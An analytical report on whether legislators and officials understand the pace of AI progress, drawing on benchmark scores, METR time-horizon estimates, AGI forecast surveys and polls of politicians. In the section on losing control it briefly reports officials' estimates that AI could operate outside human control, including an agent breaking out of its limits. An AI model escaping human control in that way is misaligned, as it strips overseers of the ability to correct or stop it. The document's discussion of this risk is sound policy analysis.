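# Do Political Leaders Understand How Fast Advanced AI Is Developing?

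## What the question asks and how fast AI has advanced

Legislators, ministers and heads of government decide how their countries regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and which of its dangers to prepare for. Few of them have a technical background, and the technology changes a good deal in the time it takes to write a law. A government that misjudges the speed of change can pass rules for systems that nobody uses any more, or spend money and political effort on abilities that AI does not yet have.

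In September 2026, the California senator Adam Schiff asked in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". He wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI from companies and researchers, many of them in his own state, and added, "I'm not sure everyone in Congress has been doing the same." He gave no evidence about any colleague, so this is a suspicion, and he has AI bills of his own to promote. He also wrote that AI is disrupting life faster "than even AI labs themselves believed possible", which partly excuses the people he criticises. If the pace surprised the people who build the systems, it may also have surprised legislators who were paying attention.

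The leaders in question are legislators, ministers, heads of government and officials who did not come from the technology sector. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, is a borderline case. He is a politician by occupation, but Roll Call (2023) described him as a computer scientist when he was urging Congress not to "stay on the sidelines". Despite his training, he said in July 2026 that AI had "accelerated much more quickly than I thought possible" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026).

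Schiff warned that the country was hurtling towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. Definitions vary, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on the definition used. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The word has also had a second, confusing meaning in Washington since September 2026, when an executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

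### Four meanings of understanding

Understanding the pace of AI can mean at least four things for a leader. The least demanding is awareness, which means having heard that AI is improving quickly and that some experts are worried. The second is current knowledge, a fair idea of what frontier models can and cannot do now. The third is an outlook, a reasoned view of where the models are heading that could be written down with a date and checked later. The fourth is policy judgement, which means seeing what follows for laws and budgets, for instance that a rule listing today's risky abilities will soon need revising. A poll that asks legislators whether AI worries them measures their awareness and very little of the other three.

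People who know current AI models very well can still forecast their progress poorly, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Few people know more about what current models can do than Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. In January 2026, her central guess was that by the end of the year the best model would be able to succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer 24 hours. The record then was about five hours. Within seven weeks METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

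A person also doesn't have to acquire the four in order. Schiff calls himself "far from an expert", and his outlook comes from the people he has talked to. He still has a specific policy, a law that would put independent monitors inside every AI company.

### Scores on the same test

A simple way to see the pace is to compare the best models' scores on a fixed test, or benchmark, at two dates. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require the solver to work out a rule from a few examples. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the test's makers, ARC Prize, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

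The next test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player into small interactive environments. At launch, people could solve all of them, while frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the same standard conditions, and 100% when the testers adapted the setup to OpenAI's models.

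Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many academic disciplines, rose similarly over a longer period. The best score on the full set was 8% when Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025). Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Some of that gain may come from the model's use of tools in the later run.

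The two ARC-AGI-2 scores are eighteen months apart. A legislator who last looked closely in May 2025 would have seen a leading model fail nearly every puzzle, and might reasonably have concluded that this kind of reasoning was a long way off.

Even the latest scores mostly describe models that outsiders can use, and companies have stronger models than the ones they release. A developer can test and use a new model before anyone outside the company sees it. METR measures some unreleased models but publishes its estimates only once a model is public, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

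Closer access has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the nonprofit had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. The conclusion was published, but legislators have no way to check it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it as progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

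### The length of task a model can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) proposed METR's best-known measure, which expresses AI ability in human working time. A minister could plan around that more easily than around a percentage on a puzzle test.

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times (an average that keeps one very slow attempt from dominating) and treats it as the length of the task. Each AI model then attempts every task several times. Models succeed less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline:

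$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve falls. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. So $h$ is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, which METR calls the model's 50% time horizon.

That length was 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. It was about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. In November 2026 METR released a new version of the measure with much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6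 Astra now manages tasks of about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that is already the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, with more than a month of the year left, though the comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

The figure measures how difficult tasks are, though people often take it for the time an AI can work by itself. METR says that models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's success rate also varies between tasks of the stated length, rather than being 50% on each one. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

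How quickly the length grows matters most for lawmaking. In its January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019 and about 131 days since 2023. The latest figure, which Faisal also takes from The Information, is roughly 3.6 months.

Suppose the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every $d$ months and a bill takes 18 months to pass. The length doubles $18/d$ times in that period, so when the bill becomes law, models can complete tasks $2^{18/d}$ times as long as the models its drafters had in mind could. If $d = 6$, three doublings make the tasks 8 times as long. If the best model could handle a one-hour task when the bill was introduced, the best model when it becomes law can handle an eight-hour task, or a full working day.

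| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR, trend since 2019 | about 7 times |
| 6 months | round number for the example | 8 times |
| 131 days | METR, trend since 2023 | about 18 times |
| 3.6 months | Faisal, November 2026 | 32 times |

The answer depends heavily on $d$. A leader who knew the long-run trend but not that it had steepened would expect a sevenfold increase, when the increase would be 32-fold if the latest rate holds. The same calculation applies to old information. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a year-old briefing describes models with about a tenth of the present task length. Eighteen months is only an illustration, but it is fair to assume that legislation will pass slowly in the United States. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but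 that the path may be long.

### What the measure leaves out

Nguyen and Fithian credit METR's chart with helping to set off calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from Senator Bernie Sanders. They also give a reason not to read "8 times" as eight times as capable. When they re-estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI, they found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in task length.

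The figures for individual models are rough, especially for the best models. Until the November update, METR had few long tasks, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In a March analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) found that excluding publicly available tasks lowered the figure to just over 7 hours. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, complained that many people overstate its precision.

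The doubling time is more robust than the task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3. The worked example needs only the doubling time, so such errors should have little effect on it. The trend could still be off if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

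A more serious difficulty is that most work is unlike METR's tasks. METR chose problems whose solutions a program can check, and companies can train models on such problems far more easily than on work where success is a matter of opinion. For its November update, METR tried some work of that second kind, asking models to design new tests for AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's retelling of an MIT Technology Review article. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office, and that none met the standard it sets for employees.

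Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. If a model has to succeed four times in five, the tasks it can handle are much shorter. In METR's March analysis, the length for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to little more than one.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates of this stricter kind with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart's trend implies. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models, so he inferred them from a different index of AI ability. He also had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. His comparison does not refute the trend on METR's own tasks, but a minister who wants to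 know what AI will do in a tax office next year should probably give more weight to the in-house figures. METR's tasks are a closer match for an attack on a bank's software, where the attacker can try repeatedly and knows at once whether an attempt has worked.

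## When officials and researchers expect human-level AI

The most detailed figures on when people in government expect AGI come from officials rather than politicians. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed 111 people with experience of American national security. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median respondent expected an "AGI-like" system by 2032. Large panels of AI experts tend to give dates around the middle of the century. These officials therefore appear to expect AGI much sooner than researchers do, which is surprising if governments are supposed to be falling behind. Some of the gap comes from differences in how the surveys asked their questions, and some from which officials were willing to answer 70 questions about AI.

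### Who took part

The sample is unusually senior. Of the 111 respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and the group included former under secretaries and retired generals. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote the survey, said at the launch that her institute had found such people very hard to reach. Her remarks appear in Mauro's (2026) collection of launch interviews, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

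IST found its respondents through professional networks and then asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 to anyone who finished. Most people filled in the questionnaire online, which took 30 to 50 minutes, and 16 answered in an interview.

Officials who find AI dull or overblown are unlikely to spend most of an hour taking part. The respondents' backgrounds are consistent with this. More than 93% had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on the risks and opportunities of AI as part of their job. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who regard AI as an important policy issue. The foreword, by IST's chief executive and a retired general, describes the sample size as "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction", but a larger sample only reduces random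 error. It doesn't correct the bias that results if a think tank's contacts lean one way.

The survey was funded by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit behind a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST describes the institute as a partner in the project as well as a funder, and says that IST's supporters do not determine its conclusions. Nothing in the published method suggests that the funder biased the answers. But the institute had an interest in a survey that found officials worried, and its head of AI and national security used the results to call for action in IST's press release.

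### Human-level AI by 2032

The survey defined an AGI-like system as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and a superintelligence-like system as one that would significantly surpass people in all domains. For each forecast, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. Someone who answers 2028, 2032 and 2050 thinks AGI is as likely as not by 2032 but sees a 10% chance that it will not have arrived by 2050. The survey's analysis uses the 50% year as the person's best guess.

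For AGI, 63% of respondents gave a best guess of 2032 or earlier, and 80% gave one of 2035 or earlier. These figures are shares of respondents, whereas other surveys report probabilities. The median year by which respondents saw a 90% chance of AGI was 2040, according to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey.

The median date given for superintelligence was 2038, six years after the median date for AGI. The median gap between each respondent's two dates was five years (the median of the gaps need not equal the gap between the medians). Respondents disagreed more about superintelligence than about AGI. Twenty people, nearly a fifth of the sample, said that the step from AGI to superintelligence would never happen, and several rejected both terms in their written comments as useless for policy.

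About one in six respondents had trouble with the form of the question. The appendix on data cleaning reports that 19 gave their three years in an impossible order, for example with the 90% year before the 50% year. The authors reversed two of these answers, which were exactly backwards, and kept only the middle year from the other 17. The discarded years don't affect the median of 2032, but the 2040 figure depends on respondents having understood what a 90% chance meant.

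### Losing control, and how much risk to accept

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents answered 10% or more. Answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%.

IST's press release misreported this result. It says that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", but 33% was the median probability respondents gave, not the share who expected the scenario. The published spread implies that between a quarter and a half of respondents thought it more likely than not. Mauro records that at the launch the survey's lead author went further and described respondents as "very confident" that AI would escape human control, which a median probability of one in three does not support.

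It is also hard to know what respondents had in mind. They gave far lower odds for a catastrophe, defined in the survey as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. Most put the chance of that below 10%, while 26% put it at 10% or higher. A majority put the chance of human extinction below 1%. Evidently many could imagine AI outside human control without mass death. Some written comments describe a gradual process in which people hand over so much work to AI that they no longer know what they have handed over. Others may have been thinking of a single AI agent that breaks out of its limits and has to be shut down. The 33% figure covers both events, which would require very different planning.

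The most quoted result is that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues got there by comparing two answers from each person, the estimated chance of a catastrophe and the highest chance that society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Many people wouldn't name an acceptable level, and 24% said they were too uncertain to do so. That left 56 people with a usable answer to both questions:

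- 25 of them (45%) put the risk in a higher range than the one they would accept
- 9 (16%) put it in the same range
- 22 (39%) put it in a lower one

The 61% is therefore 34 people. Nine of them chose the same range for both questions, and because the ranges are broad, their estimates may be slightly above or below their limits. Even if IST had picked the 56 at random, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. The report's summary includes the qualifier "of those who answered both questions", while the foreword and press release refer to a majority of respondents or experts. It would be fair to say that among officials willing to name a limit, somewhat more thought the danger was above it than below it.

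### What researchers and forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a standing panel that answered between April 20 and May 11. The survey was finishing as IST collected its first answers. The institute questions experts (AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists), superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public.

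The panel used a much more demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a middle date of 2050. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a middle date of 2047.

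The best-known source on researchers alone is a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published AI research. It appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field of such forecasts, reports that the median answer was a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), put even odds at around 2040 to 2050. The surveys used different definitions and chose respondents differently, so their agreement may be a coincidence rather than a sign that expert opinion has held steady for over a decade.

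Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI far sooner. Demis Hassabis expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years and is "updating nearer and nearer", the Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg means a less capable system than Hassabis does, as the word "minimal" suggests.

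| Who answered | When | What has to exist | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 US security practitioners | April–July 2026 | AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Commercial AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
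| Published AI researchers | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 (65% chance) |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' dates are close to those of the professional forecasting community, but that depends on which forecasters one picks. They cite the AI Futures Project's model and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first "weakly general" AI. They do not cite the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose dates are 15 to 18 years later, although two of them work at the institute. The two sources they cite also set a lower bar than the panel does. The Metaculus question requires only weak generality. The AI Futures model, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*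 (2026), originally predicted the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. That definition covers one occupation, while the panel's covers every office job.

### Why the dates differ

Wording alone can move these forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked one group of professionals about high-level machine intelligence, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines can do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the answers should be similar, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the medians were more than 69 years apart. A gap of 18 years between two groups who answered different questions may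 therefore partly reflect the wording, not just a difference in what they expect.

The IST definition is looser than the panel's. It does not specify whether "human-level" means an average person or an excellent one, how much the system may cost, or who decides when that level has been reached. A respondent could reasonably picture a system that knows roughly as much as an educated person about any subject, and conclude that 2026 models are nearly there. The panel's definition requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that AI is slow to master could delay the date by years.

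Another difference lies in the "if". The panel's 2050 is a conditional date: it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. To get the plain probability of AGI by some year $y$, one has to multiply:

$$P(\text{AGI by } y) = P(\text{AGI before 2100}) \times P(\text{AGI by } y \mid \text{AGI before 2100})$$

For the median expert, the first term is 0.8, and the second is 0.25 for 2039, 0.5 for 2050 and 0.75 for 2065. Multiplying the two terms gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. AGI would then become as likely as not in the late 2050s, well after the headline date. This is approximate, because it multiplies medians from separate questions instead of using each person's answers. But it shows that comparing "2032" with "2050" makes the two groups look closer than they are.

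The typical IST respondent thought AGI was 90% likely by around 2040, while the typical expert on the panel put the chance at about 20% by 2039. The panel's stricter definition must account for some of that gap, but I doubt it accounts for all of it.

The experts expect AI to keep improving before the late dates they give for human-level AI. The median expert on the same panel forecast that a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours or more in 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. So they expect AI to do day-long software tasks reliably within a few years, but to take much longer to do every other desk job. An IST respondent who expects AGI in 2032 may expect similar progress in software but think the other jobs will follow sooner.

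The forecasts also depend on who was asked. The panel's experts include economists and policy researchers, who may think more than engineers do about how slowly offices change. The AI researchers who answer surveys may be unusually hopeful about their field. IST reached officials who already worried about AI or worked on it. Hassabis and Legg can see models that the public can't, but they work for a company that benefits when investors and governments believe AGI is near.

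The two 2026 surveys overlapped by 12 days, so timing explains little of the difference between them. IST did collect answers for two months longer, though, during which Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Mythos 5, and several respondents wrote that their own forecasts had shortened in recent months. Timing matters much more for the 2023 survey, whose respondents answered in the year of GPT-4, when METR's measure was four minutes. Their forecast of 2047 should not be taken as what researchers think now.

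The officials in the IST survey probably expect AGI sooner than most experts do, but later than the heads of Google DeepMind do. We won't know how far apart the officials and experts are until someone asks both groups the same question, using the same definition of AGI.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have recently underestimated how quickly AI would improve on specific tests of ability, so expecting AGI sooner than they do is not necessarily a mistake.

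In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a long forecasting tournament. One question concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). One surprise can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but the superforecasters, who had the best general record, did worse on this question than the subject experts.

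Something similar happened to the 2026 panel before its survey closed. The institute asked for the longest software task, in human working time, that a model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record when the survey began was 1.5 hours. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, with three days of the survey left, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the forecasts for the end of the year. Cotra's January forecast had the same problem.

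Mathematics gives a third, less damning case. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2025 round, the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or lower. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026, 14 years before the deadline. Most of the experts had thought a solution by 2040 more likely than not, so they weren't wrong, but few can have expected one so soon.

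All of these errors are in the same direction, and the experts have begun to adjust their forecasts. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These increases are small, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer.

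There are good reasons not to draw firm conclusions about AGI from this record. Contests and software tasks have clear answers, so success on them is weaker evidence of how AI would perform in a hospital or a ministry. Forecasts that overestimate the pace of AI also take longer to be proved wrong, so they are under-represented among the results so far. The best-known early forecast of broad human-level ability was far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

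The experts' estimate of 2050 may well be too late, and an official who says 2032 may turn out to be closer. The forecasting record supports moving the experts' dates earlier, but not by a specific number of years, because no forecast of AGI itself has yet come true.

### Agreement about the present, disagreement about the future

People may give late dates for human-level AI because they don't know what AI can already do. Anthropic tested a similar idea in August 2026 by asking its own staff and the American public mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

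Yet Anthropic staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could do at the time and disagreed about the years to come, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The questionnaire listed eight tasks, from everyday emails to Nobel-level science, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional. Asked how much of their own working time AI could cover by 2030, American workers said 28% on average and Anthropic staff said 75%.

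In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups differed mainly in how far they thought the technology would go and in how much time they said it saves. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows the same pattern. The public's forecast of how long a software task AI could complete by the end of 2026 was only slightly below the experts'. But the two groups differed by seven years on the eight-hour task, a milestone only a little further off, which the public expected in 2037 and the experts in 2030.

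The Anthropic comparison has weaknesses. The 1,334 staff work for a company whose value depends on fast progress, and the 10,980 members of the public came from an online panel that people choose to join. The public could also answer "don't know", an option the staff didn't have, and the analysis left out the 12% to 21% who chose it, depending on the question. Counting them would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. None of this would close the 52-point gap. When the pollsters repeated the question in September, the public's figure had risen from 39% to 44%.

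A demonstration of the latest model may therefore not be enough for political leaders. It can correct a minister's idea of what AI does today without changing the minister's expectations for 2030. Anthropic's staff have closely watched one model replace another, and the study tentatively attributes much of the difference to this experience. The staff may instead have spent too long among people who agree with them, and the survey can't show which explanation is right.

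### Officials who work on AI and politicians who do not

The best reason not to treat the IST respondents' answers as those of government at large is that many respondents wrote that their colleagues did not share their view. Asked about the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, they most often named the speed of change. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others described colleagues who were only now starting conversations that specialists had held years before, and senior officials who lacked the technical knowledge to check what companies told them.

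The question encouraged such answers because it assumed that a gap existed. Specialists also tend to think that everyone else neglects their subject. The complaints also differed. One respondent said that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to fit into military equipment. Another said that the community expects too much of AI in some areas and too little in others.

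IST sent 350 invitations, and 111 people responded. If all 111 answered the AGI question, about 89 of them expected AGI by 2035. If everyone who didn't complete the survey expected a later date, the share would fall from 80% to about a quarter. That assumption is extreme, and the true share among the people invited is surely higher. But even the invitation list came from the contacts of a think tank that works on AI, and all the respondents were based in the United States.

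The survey may have included very few elected politicians. Of the respondents with government experience, 17% (about 16 people) had worked in or for Congress, a category that combines members of Congress with their staff and the agencies that support them.

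## What legislators say they know, and whether they use AI

Pollsters have questioned elected politicians about AI only a few times, mostly asking how well the politicians think they understand it. The larger polls date from 2022 and 2023, when the technology was much weaker. Evidence from 2026 is mostly about whether politicians use AI. In September, more than two dozen members of Congress and governors told Axios that they did not use it or had rarely done so, which astonished some of their colleagues.

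### British MPs in 2023

YouGov polled 108 UK MPs online between May 3 and 31, 2023, for Appraise, a network of people who work in AI policy and advocacy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 23% felt they understood AI's implications for citizens and society, and 44% were optimistic about AI. Appraise describes the sample as representative of the House of Commons at the time.

YouGov's sample covers a sixth of the House, so 23% is only about 25 MPs. If YouGov had drawn the names at random, the true figure for all 650 MPs would probably be between 16% and 30%. It's safe to conclude that most MPs did not claim to understand AI's implications, but it's hard to be more exact.

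The question was also demanding. An MP who followed AI research closely might have said no, because nobody knew in 2023 what AI would do to society. Another might have said yes after thinking hard about jobs, without knowing what the current models could do.

Carter reported in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* that 45% of the MPs thought AI was developing too fast and 22% disagreed. Two-thirds therefore had an opinion about the speed of AI, but fewer than a quarter said they understood its implications, so at least 44% had an opinion about its speed without claiming to understand its implications. That may be reasonable, since people may well think something is moving too fast because they can't follow it. But "too fast" is a complaint about how society is coping, so an MP could agree with it while picturing almost any rate of progress.

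The MPs judged regulators more harshly than themselves. Only 6% thought that existing regulators had the skills to govern AI, and 69% had no confidence in them. The share who thought regulators had the skills was similar among Conservative (7%) and Labour (6%) MPs, although a Conservative government had just published a plan that relied on those regulators to govern AI. Many MPs had no settled view on particular uses of AI. For the four uses reported in Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do*, between 23% and 32% of MPs either did not know or were neutral.

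Appraise does not appear to have repeated the poll, and most of the MPs in the House at that time have since been replaced. YouGov polled 108 MPs again in January 2025, for the organisation Civic Future. *Civic Future MP polling* (2025) shows that more than half of the weighted sample had first entered Parliament at the 2024 election. The poll was about training, and some 55% of MPs said that new members get too little of it, while 76% thought new members would value help with running an office and handling constituents' problems. The list of subjects they could choose from included economics and foreign policy but not science or technology. The limited later evidence on British parliamentarians' familiarity with AI comes from campaigners who brief them.

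### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey, conducted with CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls elected officials. CivicPulse drew random samples from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves, so the survey allows a rare comparison of officials' views before and after the release.

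Hatz and colleagues asked officials whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their position now. Over both waves, 30% said they would, and a little over half said they would not (52% in the paper's summary, 54% in its results section). This is a better question than Appraise's because it is tied to a decision, such as voting on a contract for AI software, which makes the answers fairly specific.

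However, 57% thought it unlikely that their local government would face any such decision in the next few years. Local officials who don't expect one have little reason to read up on AI, so the low figure may partly reflect sensible priorities. Hatz and colleagues warn against applying their results to state or federal politicians.

The share of the officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% a year later. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. CivicPulse surveyed different people each time, which could by itself produce a change. But the second sample had slightly more Republicans, who are less likely to support regulation, so the shift in opinion is probably real.

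The officials' expectations changed much less. Hatz and colleagues asked about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050 on jobs, surveillance, the economy and many other things, and found no statistically significant difference between the survey years on any of them. On a broader question about AI's overall effect up to 2100, negative answers rose from 35% to 55%. They conclude that the surge of attention had not yet made local officials more confident or better prepared. Many officials seem to have become convinced by ChatGPT that AI needed rules, without getting a clearer idea of what AI would do.

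### Ohio and Washington in 2026

The most recent poll of legislators drew only 40 replies. It was the March 2, 2026 edition of the Gongwer-Werth poll, a regular anonymous survey of Ohio's legislature, and it included six questions about AI. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports that most respondents use AI in their legislative work and think it makes them more efficient. Only 3% said that people should avoid it.

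Using AI had not settled their views on policy. When asked whether government should use more AI in its operations, 38% were undecided. Most Democrats (73%) wanted the federal government to regulate AI, while Republicans were split among the states (40%), the federal government (28%) and no regulation (8%), with the rest undecided. These percentages are consistent with 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case the 73% is eleven people and the 8% is two.

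About 30% of the General Assembly's 132 members took part in the poll. Legislators who find AI useful are probably more willing to answer questions about it than those who have never used a chatbot. For the whole assembly, the poll shows only that at least 21 members, or 16%, use AI for their work.

No similar poll seems to exist for members of Congress or the European Parliament. Surveys of Washington tend to mix politicians with many more other people. In *AI use surges among policymakers*, Hawkins (2026) reported on a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. In it, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which puts AI level with experts and web searches as a source. Congress has 535 voting members, so even if all of them had replied, nearly three-quarters of the answers would have come from staff and officials.

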